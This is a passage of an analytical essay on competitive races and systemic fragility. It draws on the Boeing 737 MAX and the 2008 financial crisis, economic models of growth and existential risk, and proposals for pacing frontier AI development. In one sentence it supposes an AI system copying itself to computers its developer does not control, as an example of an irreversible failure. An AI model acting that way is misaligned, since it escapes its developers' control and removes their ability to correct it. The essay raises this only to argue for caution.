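| Kind of tie | Effect on losses | Effect on the incentive to be careful |
|---|---|---|
| A market with many independent sellers | Spreads local losses and speeds recovery | Buyers can leave a careless seller |
| A network in which one failure can reach everybody | Makes very large losses more likely | Weakens it as the number of unprotected members grows |
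| Custom suppliers at many stages | Can turn a small general shock into a collapse | Weakens it, because each company counts only its own gain |
| A hub that one government controls | Adds political disputes to the possible causes of failure | Gives users a reason to find alternatives, but those take time |
| A danger that harms both sides | Makes the worst outcome a shared one | Strengthens it if one side's restraint makes both safer |

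Manheim's premise is therefore too broad. Interdependence raises the risk when a failure can spread through a connection faster than people can block it or find a substitute, and when each actor's precautions mainly protect others or fail to protect the actor from its neighbours. Importing more food each year could make a country safer if it bought from many places with different weather. A country that imported no food could still be in danger if all its farms ran the same irrigation software.

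## Two earlier races: the Boeing 737 MAX and finance before 2008

Two past cases test Manheim's whole claim. Boeing hurried the 737 MAX to match a rival's aircraft, and a design flaw led to 346 deaths but did not stop air travel. Banks competed for returns before 2008, and losses on American mortgages led to a worldwide recession.

### An aircraft that Boeing had not planned

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines designed to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 per cent. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner business told staff that he did not expect to put new engines on the rival 737, and that Boeing would probably build an entirely new aircraft by the end of the decade. In spring 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, warned that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August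 Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, a 737 with new engines. One analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

This was a race because an airline that buys a fleet and trains its pilots to fly it may not switch back for many years. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that the rivalry put Boeing under great pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and the programme's former head recalled that one of their mantras was "the value of a day". In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours of work from its tests of the aircraft's electronics.

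Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would have taken airlines time and money. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 aircraft, so the promise could have cost Boeing about $391 million.

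### Software that relied on one sensor

The new engines were larger and sat further forward and higher on the wings, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make the software push the nose down in normal flight.

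Boeing had several warnings. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The next year Boeing gave the software more power at low speeds without repeating its analysis of possible failures. Hours after managers approved that change, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove any mention of MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed without knowing about the change.

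The promise about training explains the flaw better than the cost of a second sensor, which cannot be the reason because the aircraft already had one. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact", so employees planned to describe it as an addition to an older system. The race therefore gave Boeing a reason to draw less attention to MCAS, which made people outside the company less likely to find the flaw.

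But the race was only one of the causes. The chief engineer who approved the redesign told investigators he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor. Critics blame a shift from engineering towards profit after Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, so it could have afforded more testing. Airbus was in the same race and had no comparable failure, though its A320 stands higher off the ground, which leaves more room for large engines.

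### Two crashes and a grounding

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to switch off power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The crew that flew the plane the next day did not know to do this. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people.

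Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including maintenance errors. After the second crash, American and French investigators argued that their Ethiopian colleagues had paid too little attention to the crew's actions. These points affect how much blame Boeing bears, but investigators agreed that MCAS had a central role in both crashes.

Every MAX had the same software and therefore the same flaw (a common-mode flaw), but one crash did not cause the next. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a repair, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

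The second crash came 132 days after the first. China, the European Union, Canada and others then grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed three days after the second crash. Grounding the aircraft removed the danger at once, but the repair took much longer, and the FAA did not let the MAX fly again until November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and cannot activate repeatedly, and pilots train in a simulator. Good Morning America (2020) reported that American, Canadian, Brazilian and European authorities met in September 2020 to review the new training.

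Airbus and Boeing both needed certification, but this common rule did not prevent the flaw in the 737 MAX. The FAA had delegated many checks to Boeing employees, 39 per cent of whom reported "undue pressure" in a company survey. An unfinished FAA review nevertheless concluded that Boeing had complied with the rules. It helped that each country could ban the aircraft from its own airspace without waiting for Washington.

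The crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by January 2020, almost fifty times the largest discount it could have owed Southwest. If that discount had been Boeing's only reason to avoid simulator training, avoiding it would have made sense only if doing so raised the chance of such a loss by less than about 2 percentage points. Boeing had other reasons, including sales to other airlines. It also had a great deal to lose, but a large potential loss does little to make managers careful if they do not recognise the risk.

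### The contest for returns

The race in finance began with low interest rates. *The Turner Review* (2009), published by Britain's then bank supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), attributed these partly to high savings in countries such as China. According to the review, investors could earn more than 3 per cent above inflation on safe government bonds in 1990, but less than 2 per cent in the years before the crisis. Investors began a "ferocious search for yield", and banks responded by bundling mortgages and other loans into securities that paid slightly more.

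A bank can also increase its returns by borrowing. Suppose three banks each earn a profit of 0.5 per cent of their assets but have different amounts of capital, meaning the owners' money that absorbs losses:

| Assets for each $1 of capital | Yearly return on capital | Fall in assets that wipes out the capital |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 5% | 10% |
| $20 | 10% | 5% |
| $40 | 20% | 2.5% |

In good years, the most fragile bank looks like the best managed one. By one measure, the five large American investment banks had as much as $40 of assets for each dollar of capital in 2007, according to Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*. Much of their borrowing was very short-term. At the end of that year, Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of capital and $383.6 billion of liabilities. It was borrowing up to $70 billion overnight, so its lenders could ruin it by refusing to renew their loans.

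Competition contributed to this. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which reported in 2011, found that pay systems designed amid "intense competition" too often rewarded quick deals. It also found that the mortgage company Fannie Mae bought more risky loans partly to increase its market share. In July 2007 Chuck Prince, the head of Citigroup, said of lending for company takeovers that while the music is playing, "you've got to get up and dance". But firms could refuse, and the commission noted that PIMCO, a large investment manager, stopped taking part in some deals as mortgage standards fell.

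Competition between banks before 2008 was mostly ordinary competition rather than a technological race, because a bank that was late to offer a new kind of mortgage security could still win customers. The case is therefore more useful for understanding interdependence than the reward for being first.

### London, New York and the weakest supervisor

Governments were also competing for the banks' business. A British law of 2000 required the FSA to consider the country's competitive position when it regulated finance. In January 2007 a report for Mayor Michael Bloomberg of New York and Senator Charles Schumer warned that New York was losing ground to London and urged American regulators to protect competitiveness when they applied new international rules on bank capital. Within the United States, financial firms could often choose their regulator, which the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission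 called "a race to the weakest supervisor".

It is harder to show that this rivalry caused the failures. The FSA admitted that it had relied too much on markets to correct themselves, but it attributed this to a philosophy that many regulators shared. Closer supervision did not reliably prevent failures, since American banks also failed. One American agency had more than 30 staff working inside a bank of Citibank's size, whereas even after its planned reforms the FSA expected to assign 10 to 20 people to a major bank, none of them permanently on site.

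Canada, whose supervision resembled Britain's, did better. The FSA thought the reason may have been Canada's limit on total borrowing and its stricter mortgage rules. Subprime loans, which go to riskier borrowers, made up only about 2.5 per cent of the Canadian mortgage market, compared with about 20 per cent of new American mortgages in 2006.

Banks also had a common rule, the Basel accords, which set international minimum levels of capital. But the accords required very little capital for securities that a bank held for trading. At one bank in the FSA's examples, such assets made up 57 per cent of total assets, yet the bank had to hold capital worth only 0.1 per cent of their value against market losses on them. Banks could follow the rule and still be very fragile, much as Boeing could certify an aircraft with a dangerous flaw.

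### From American mortgages to world trade

The losses spread in stages:

1. **Mortgages to securities.** Rating agencies assumed that if one mortgage security failed, another was very unlikely to fail at the same time, as the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission explained. But the same fall in house prices could ruin many of them together.
2. **Securities to banks.** Selling the securities should have spread the risk among many investors. In practice banks bought them from one another, so most of the losses fell on banks and similar firms that had borrowed heavily.
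3. **Banks to other lenders.** Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. The Reserve Primary Fund, in which many people kept savings they regarded as cash, had put just over 1 per cent of its assets into Lehman's debt. It could no longer repay investors in full, and they rushed to withdraw money from similar funds, which lent to ordinary companies.
4. **Credit to trade.** Companies and households postponed purchases of cars and machinery, and credit for shipments became scarcer. The volume of world trade in goods fell by about 12 per cent in 2009. Japan's banks held few American mortgage securities, but its exports collapsed and its economy shrank by more than 5 per cent.

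In the United States, nearly $11 trillion of household wealth disappeared. By early 2011 more than 26 million Americans were out of work, could not find full-time work or had given up looking. This strongly supports the part of Manheim's third premise about larger losses, because many of these people had no dealings with the banks that failed. It does little to support the fourth premise, because world output fell by less than 3 per cent in 2009, far short of Bostrom's threshold, and trade had recovered by about the end of 2010.

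### Disputed causes

Six Democrats on the inquiry commission supported its conclusions and all four Republicans dissented, according to KUNC's *Human Action and Inaction Caused 2008 Financial Crisis, Report Concludes* (2011). One dissenter, Peter Wallison, blamed American housing policy above all. The other three, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), argued in *Dissenting Statement* that housing policy alone could not explain why similar credit bubbles grew in Europe. They also doubted explanations that relied on American deregulation, because European banks failed in similar ways, often under stricter rules.

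Hennessey and colleagues' argument weakens the claim that American regulators caused the crisis by competing to be lenient. It fits better with rivalry between countries, since they gave more weight to inadequate international capital standards. But cheap credit could also have tempted a bank with no rivals to take risks. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, judged that no single theory was likely to explain the crisis fully. The GAO (2009) also heard conflicting views on whether banks' forced sales of assets had driven prices into a downward spiral.

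### Does competition make banks fragile?

Research on banking does not support a general rule that more competition means more danger. Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) makes the classic argument that competition leads banks to take more risk. A bank that expects large future profits has a lot to lose by failing. Suppose a gamble earns it 10 half the time and otherwise destroys the bank. If its future profits are worth 20, the gamble loses it 5 on average, so the bank refuses. If competition cuts those profits to 6, the bank gains 2 on average by gambling, because depositors or their insurer bear the other losses. Keeley found that American banks with more market power held more capital and could borrow more cheaply, which suggests lenders considered them safer.

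Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, pointed out that competition could instead make banks safer, by reducing the risks their borrowers take. Banks with little competition charge more for loans, and their borrowers may take more risks as a result. A business with a safe project that earns 8 per cent can repay a loan at 5 per cent. At 10 per cent the safe project would lose money, so the business may gamble on a riskier one.

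*Bank Competition and Stability* (Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens, 2013) found that banks with more market power were sounder on average, but the relationship varied greatly between countries. For example, competition weakened banks more where deposit insurance was generous and where rules restricted banks to a narrow range of activities. The finding on insurance fits Keeley's argument, because generous insurance leaves more of the loss to others. Restricting banks' activities may push those that compete hard into the same risks as each other.

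These studies compare lasting levels of competition, so they do not directly measure the effect of a race. Keeley's argument suggests that a race is most dangerous when competitors have little to lose by failing. Boeing is a reason not to rely on this too heavily, because it had many years of future profit to lose and still took the risk.

### The two cases compared

| | Boeing 737 MAX | Finance before 2008 |
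|---|---|---|
| **Prize for speed** | Large airline orders that a rival could hold for years | Fees, bonuses and market share, with little lasting reward for being first |
| **Who bore the loss** | Passengers and their families, Boeing and its customers | Banks' owners and lenders, taxpayers, homeowners, and workers in many countries |
| **How the failure spread** | The same flaw was in every MAX, but one crash did not cause another | Shared losses on mortgages led to a cascade through credit and trade |
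| **Who could stop it** | Any country, within its own airspace | Governments and central banks, mainly through loans, guarantees and rescues |

Race pressure was clearer at Boeing, but the damage spread much further in finance. This contrast fits Manheim's claim that interdependence makes races dangerous, but two cases that differ in so many ways cannot prove it.

The most important difference is that regulators could ground the aircraft but could not close the banks for long. A parked aircraft harms nobody, and passengers can usually take another. A bank that stops paying its debts can ruin its creditors, and people need to be paid. In 1933 the American government closed every bank in the country for about a week, but a twenty-month closure would have been a disaster. Asking every bank to reduce its debts quickly would also have been risky, since they might all have had to sell similar assets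 at once.

### When there is no second chance

In both cases, regulators had time after an early failure to prevent a worse one. The FAA had 132 days after the Lion Air crash. American officials had six months between the near-collapse of Bear Stearns in March 2008 and Lehman's bankruptcy. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that they knew the other investment banks shared Bear's weaknesses. Neither the FAA nor these officials used the time well enough, but both could still limit the damage afterwards.

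This would not be possible with a technology whose first serious failure is irreversible. Regulators can ground an aircraft, but they cannot recall an engineered virus that has begun to spread or an AI system that has copied itself to computers its developer does not control. Useful warnings would have to come before such a failure, from tests and near misses. Boeing had both kinds, in the 2012 simulator session and the Lion Air flight that landed safely. But Boeing did not have to give the simulator result to the FAA, and the crew that landed did not record how they had regained control.

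Some technologies could combine the dangers of both cases. If hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on one AI model, a flaw could be in every copy, as it was in the MAX, and switching the model off could stop essential services, as closing the banks would have done. A model that runs only on its developer's computers may be even easier to stop than a fleet of aircraft while few services depend on it. But each service that adopts it without keeping a working alternative makes a shutdown more disruptive and gives officials another reason to wait for more evidence, as the FAA did after the first crash.

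## Whether continued growth makes collapse more or less likely

When a hospital or a farm replaces an old technology with a better one, it usually gives up a fallback. Manheim's strong hypothesis is that complete collapse becomes almost certain if people keep doing this forever. Some economists conclude almost the opposite, that continued growth is the best way out of danger.

Manheim's hypothesis depends on six conditions, three for fragility to keep growing and three for it to end in collapse. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all six being true would be only 26 per cent. The real chance may be higher, because competition makes several of the conditions more likely at once.

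### Whether systems keep getting more fragile

Efficiency has to keep taking priority over robustness in at least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport. Because one system is enough, this condition is easy to meet at any given time, but it is much harder to show that it will hold forever. For example, a country whose food supply had failed for a long time might decide to pay for more robust farms, and later inventions might make such farms cheap.

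Manheim's hypothesis also requires that resources never become so plentiful that robustness is easy to afford. Suppose protecting the food supply costs 10 per cent of a country's output. If output grows by 2 per cent a year and the cost stays the same, protection will take about 1.4 per cent of output after a century. Manheim accepts that his hypothesis would fail in Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia", a future in which resources grow much faster than demand. He contrasts this with a scenario by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computer simulations of human minds leave less surplus to spend on robustness. A race can have a similar effect if competitors must spend their new wealth on keeping up.

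Finally, fragility grows only if weaknesses stay hard to find. If people could easily predict failures, they could replace expensive general precautions with cheaper ones aimed at particular faults.

### AI that finds weaknesses

When Manheim wrote in 2020, serious security flaws often survived for years and through many versions of a program. AI models now find such flaws much faster, which considerably weakens his condition for software. He also mentions formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program behaves as intended. These methods might guarantee limits on how far one system depends on another, and AI that could write the proofs would make them easier to produce.

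But someone still has to repair the flaws these tools find, and attackers can search with the same tools. Many weaknesses also aren't coding mistakes, such as carmakers' paint suppliers all depending on one pigment factory. To discover that dependence, an AI system would have needed purchasing records from many companies, and companies may not want to share them.

AI also helps people build new systems, which have new weaknesses. Suppose programmers add 100 hidden flaws a year, and each year find and fix 10 per cent of all existing flaws. The number of flaws eventually settles at 1,000. If AI raises the share they fix to 50 per cent, the number falls to 200. But if AI also lets them build five times as much, so that they add 500 flaws a year, it returns to 1,000. AI therefore reduces fragility only if it speeds up repair more than construction.

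### Redundancy in ecosystems

Ecosystems can be resilient without being designed to be. Manheim draws on the ecologist C. S. Holling, who traced this resilience to the diversity of species that can fill the same role. Software engineers can imitate this diversity by having separate teams write different versions of the same program, but few do, and each extra version adds repair work.

Manheim doubts that competing companies will provide diversity the way competing species do, because global markets are consolidating and large, complex banks created shared risks before the financial crisis. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe research identifying a similar worldwide trend, in which human activity expands and becomes more connected while diversity falls.

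They also describe the adaptive cycle, a theory from ecology. A system expands quickly, then slowly accumulates resources while becoming more connected and rigid. Eventually it collapses, and new kinds of organisms or strategies take its place. The rigid stage closely resembles what Manheim fears, but the cycle ends in renewal, which a complete collapse might prevent. Parts of a system can also go through the cycle separately, as when a company goes bankrupt and its industry survives. The comparison therefore supports Manheim's warning about lost diversity better than it supports the claim that collapse is inevitable. It offers limited comfort, though, because a system can recover even when most of its members die, as a forest can after a fire.

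### From fragility to collapse

Fragility leads to collapse only if people can no longer fall back on simpler technology. Manheim points out that an old program may not run on a new operating system, and the old operating system may not run on new machines. Often the only way to use the program is to emulate the old computer on a new one, so the fallback won't work if the newer technology fails.

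People are also a fallback, because they can improvise when machines fail. Manheim cites an argument by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, that competition inevitably pushes people out of automated decisions. A race could remove this protection too. But a hospital can keep paper forms and practise using them, so whether the protection is lost depends partly on what people choose to fund.

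Failures must also be rare enough for complexity to build up between them. Suppose engineers add a new layer of technology every five years. They can go back one step if a weakness appears after two years, but if it appears after 25, they will have built several more layers on top of it. Manheim argues that moderate spending on reliability can make this worse by preventing the small failures that would have revealed the weakness. The outages of 2026 are evidence that this condition is not met, because shared computer services still fail often enough for their operators to learn from the failures, at least from those they can repair.

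The last of the six conditions is that failures must be linked, and it is the best supported. Manheim cites a study of consumer goods, health care and manufacturing companies in which 12 to 13 per cent of direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further up the chain. Failures can also be linked without a common supplier. For example, the Spectre security flaws affected processors that used a common method of predicting which instructions would come next. Still, these links connect only some failures to some others.

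### When collapse is certain

Even if all six conditions hold today, eventual collapse is certain only if the cumulative hazard grows without limit. When the hazard h(t) changes over time, the chance of surviving until time T is still e^(−H), where H = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt is the cumulative hazard up to that time. If H approaches a finite number as T increases, some chance of lasting survival remains.

A constant hazard of 1 per cent a year adds up without limit, so collapse is eventually certain. A hazard that starts at 1 per cent and falls by 2 per cent a year adds up to only 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, which leaves a 61 per cent chance of lasting survival. But a hazard that falls too slowly still makes collapse certain. For example, a hazard of 1/(100 + t), t years from now, is 1 per cent today, half that after a century and 0.1 per cent after 900 years, yet it also adds up without limit.

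| Yearly hazard | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 900 years | Chance of lasting survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Starts at 1% and equals 1/(100 + t) | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Starts at 1% and falls by 2% a year | 65% | 61% | 61% |

Collapse can therefore be certain even if fragility never increases. A society can also avoid collapse after a century of increasing fragility if fragility then falls. Manheim gives reasons to expect fragility to grow but does not estimate the hazard, so his argument does not show that collapse is certain.

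Some economic models do make the hazard of extinction rise with growth. In one version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady growth raises it by the same amount every year. In another version, it rises but never passes a fixed ceiling. If growth continued forever, extinction would eventually be certain in both versions, because the hazard never falls. The paper notes that people might respond to the rising hazard by spending more on safety, unless something such as a lack of coordination prevented them.

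### The case that growth brings safety

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) develop this idea into a case for faster growth. They study existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. This is a narrower category than collapse, which includes events from which people might recover.

They argue that halting technological development is not safe if existing technology is already dangerous, because the hazard would stay above zero and catastrophe would eventually be certain. Lasting survival requires the hazard to fall towards zero quickly enough. If the world must first spend 50 years at a hazard of 1 per cent a year, it has a 61 per cent chance of surviving that period. If technology develops twice as fast and the dangerous period lasts only 25 years, the chance is 78 per cent. If no safe period ever comes,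 faster development does not change the eventual outcome.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect a safer future because richer societies will give up more consumption for safety. In their model, technology sets the most that people could consume, A, and a planner chooses the share x that they do consume. The hazard is a constant multiplied by A^α x^β, so better technology raises it and giving up consumption lowers it. While people are poor, extra consumption matters a great deal and the planner accepts the danger. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have a more valuable future to lose, so the planner gives up more consumption to reduce the hazard. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, in what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the change as a "pivot to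 safety".

In their illustrative simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. The chance of lasting survival is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, so the direct benefit of speed is small in this example. The safety policy is also very demanding. Their formulas imply that the share of possible consumption that people enjoy would eventually halve about every 58 years, though consumption would keep growing.

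The result depends on several assumptions:

- **Extra consumption loses its value quickly.** Economists measure this with a number, γ. If γ is above 1, as many of them estimate, lasting survival is possible. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is eventually certain even under the planner's best policy, because the planner keeps accepting too much danger in exchange for consumption.
- **Money can buy enough safety.** The model requires β to be larger than α, so that spending all new wealth on safety would lower the hazard. In an earlier draft, Aschenbrenner warned that averting a catastrophe might be impossible if danger grew strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research fell rapidly.
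- **Technology keeps improving.** If it stopped while the hazard was above zero, catastrophe would again be certain. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, argues that thermodynamic limits will end economic growth in less than 400 years. Naudé's paper is speculative and compares growth to cancer, but physical limits are a serious problem for any argument that needs growth to continue forever.

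### Who chooses the safety policy

The planner in this model does not have to care much about the distant future, but must be able to set policy for everyone and count everyone's losses. No such authority exists for the world. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a post about Aschenbrenner's earlier model, notes that reducing these risks is a global public good, so real societies are unlikely to fund it properly.

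Actual spending suggests that the world is far from the planner's policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that people spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly a ten-thousandth of 1 per cent of world output. They consider this a great underestimate because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures that also serve other purposes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, found that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on AI risk could be justified in most of the scenarios he considered, even without counting the welfare of future generations. Even if Ord's figure was a hundred times too low, spending in 2020 was far below that level.

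A race further weakens the link between wealth and safety. In an online discussion of the earlier model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that fear of being conquered can lead countries to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. If two rivals both double their wealth, each can spend more on safety, but each also faces a rival that can spend more on the race. Growth may still help, since richer rivals have more to lose from a shared disaster, but it does not give them a reason to trust each other.

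Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a sufficiently severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion. They also say their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies, because one of the main ways growth reduces danger in their model is by bringing strict regulation sooner.

### When speed itself is dangerous

Developing a technology may be dangerous, as well as living with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a number, ζ, to describe how the yearly hazard depends on the speed of development. If policy doesn't change, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each stage. The total danger therefore stays the same if ζ is 1, but doubles if ζ is 2, because the yearly hazard quadruples. A race is likely to raise ζ if competitors save time by testing less. A planner could respond by spending more on safety, and the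 effect of speed would then depend on how well that spending worked.

Faster technological development is also dangerous if safety doesn't improve faster with it. In a simplified version of one of their counterexamples, suppose that new technology raises the hazard by 2 per cent a year and safety research lowers it by 4 per cent a year, however fast technology develops. The hazard then falls by about 2 per cent a year, and a world where it starts at 1 per cent a year has a 61 per cent chance of lasting survival. If a race doubles the speed of technology, the two effects cancel out, so the hazard stays at 1 per cent a year and catastrophe is eventually certain.

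Whether growth makes collapse more likely therefore depends largely on whether safety improves with technology or with time. New vaccines and better ways to detect diseases come from technology, so faster progress brings them sooner. Training repair crews, mapping which systems depend on each other and negotiating agreements between rivals all take time, which may be too short in a race.

In the abstract of a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero, and that this rate may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases consumption without adding to total risk. This is a strong objection to the idea that stopping is always safest, but it doesn't show whether a race would push technology past the safest speed.

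### How much danger growth is worth

Growth might be worth some danger even if it does not make the world safer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones considers an AI system that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a person's yearly consumption. The 1 per cent risk is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain, so running the system for another year is worth it. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption, and a planner would stop the system once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption.

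How soon that happens depends on γ:

| γ | Years of running the system | Final consumption compared with today | Total chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the danger is 2 per cent a year, another year brings a loss equivalent to 12 per cent of consumption, and the planner never starts. But a racing company that counted only a third of that loss would weigh 4 per cent against a gain of 10 per cent, and would carry on.

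Longer lives can justify far more risk than higher consumption can. In Jones's second model, AI brings a single, immediate chance of extinction. With γ at 2, a planner would accept a chance of up to 4.9 per cent for growth of 10 per cent a year, and only 7.1 per cent for infinite consumption. If AI brought the 10 per cent growth and also raised life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the planner would accept up to 29 per cent.

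Jones admits that the yearly risks in the first model are made up. Both models treat a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, although many people think extinction is much worse. They also leave out the option of waiting until the technology is safer.

### Slow adoption of a fast-growing technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study that option in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology makes output grow faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely, so a planner adopts the technology slowly at first and faster later.

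In one example, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. If 20 years pass without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. Half of the industries using the technology could not switch back. The planner takes about 40 years to adopt the technology everywhere if it raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

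When a technology could do great damage, faster growth leads to slower adoption, because the technology's power to do harm grows too and because a short delay sacrifices little compared with the prosperity that follows. Faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology sooner if the damage would be small compared with what it produces.

In the model, private companies adopt new technology too quickly because they count only their own losses. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy, and so be among the first to adopt the technology when society would want it to be last.

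This conclusion is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, since a society could develop technology quickly but adopt it slowly. A race makes this difficult, because companies need sales to pay for development. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how widely they use the technology. If people can learn only by using it, early trials in a few industries may be worthwhile.

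In the model, industries that are less likely to be stuck with the technology after a disaster should adopt it sooner. A hospital that keeps its staff able to work without AI therefore has less reason to wait.

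## Ways to make safety pay during a race

A company that keeps a fallback, or delays a launch to finish its tests, pays the whole cost while others share the benefit. Policies can change how the cost and benefit are shared. Each premise of Manheim's claim suggests different remedies, all of which work only if somebody can check compliance.

| Premise | Remedy | What someone must check | Who could check it |
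|---|---|---|---|
| **Actors underfund robustness** | Liability, compulsory insurance, capital surcharges | How much a failure would cost others, and whether the company could pay | Courts, insurers, financial supervisors |
| **Races make this worse** | A common limit on speed | How much effort each competitor puts into more capable systems | Inspectors whom all competitors trust |
| | Safety audits | Whether safeguards work | Auditors whom the company does not choose |
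| | A smaller prize for speed | Whether customers can switch suppliers | Competition authorities |
| **Interdependence spreads losses and weakens care** | Barriers between systems, varied suppliers | Which systems share a hidden dependency | Regulators who can see supplier records |
| **Losses can be catastrophic** | Stocks and backups | Whether they work when the main system is off | Public agencies, through drills |

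### Limits on speed

A company that slows down alone gives up part of its chance of winning, and its rivals remain nearly as dangerous as before. In Gan's model of three AI labs, the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent if nobody limits research on more capable AI. A limit lowers it as follows:

| Most computing power a lab may use for this research | Only one lab obeys | All three obey |
|---|---|---|
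| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |

When one lab keeps to the 10 per cent limit, the other two reduce their research only from 50 to 46 per cent of their computing power. That lab achieves less than a third of what the common rule would. A joint promise would also fail, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, when co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or pause the most advanced work together. They wanted several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. Quartz reported that they did not propose that Anthropic stop alone, because that would only change who leads. Anthropic had already retreated from an earlier pledge to halt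 development if conditions became dangerous, and blamed a political climate that favoured national competitiveness. If that explanation is right, the retreat shows how weak one company's promise can be.

In July, employees of leading AI companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. By late September it had more than 1,300 signatures, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

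Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, then proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

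Amodei wrote that pausing AI made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gan's case for delay depends on safety researchers learning something useful in the meantime, which current models make more likely.

Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh object that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. They have a point, since a rule that slows everyone equally also preserves everyone's position. Amodei promised developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a rule can suit the leaders and still make other people safer. One way to judge a proposal is by whom it restricts most. A limit on the most capable systems would restrict the leader first, whereas an expensive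 licence would be hardest on a small newcomer.

China is a more serious difficulty. If only companies in democracies slow down, the size of their lead limits how much time they can gain without losing it. DeepSeek needed four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, so the second step alone might not provide the year or two that Amodei wants. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition should have the power to certify the most dangerous systems, and proposes a United Nations process on verification. Such a body would be more acceptable to Beijing, but it would need inspection powers that neither Beijing nor Washington has offered.

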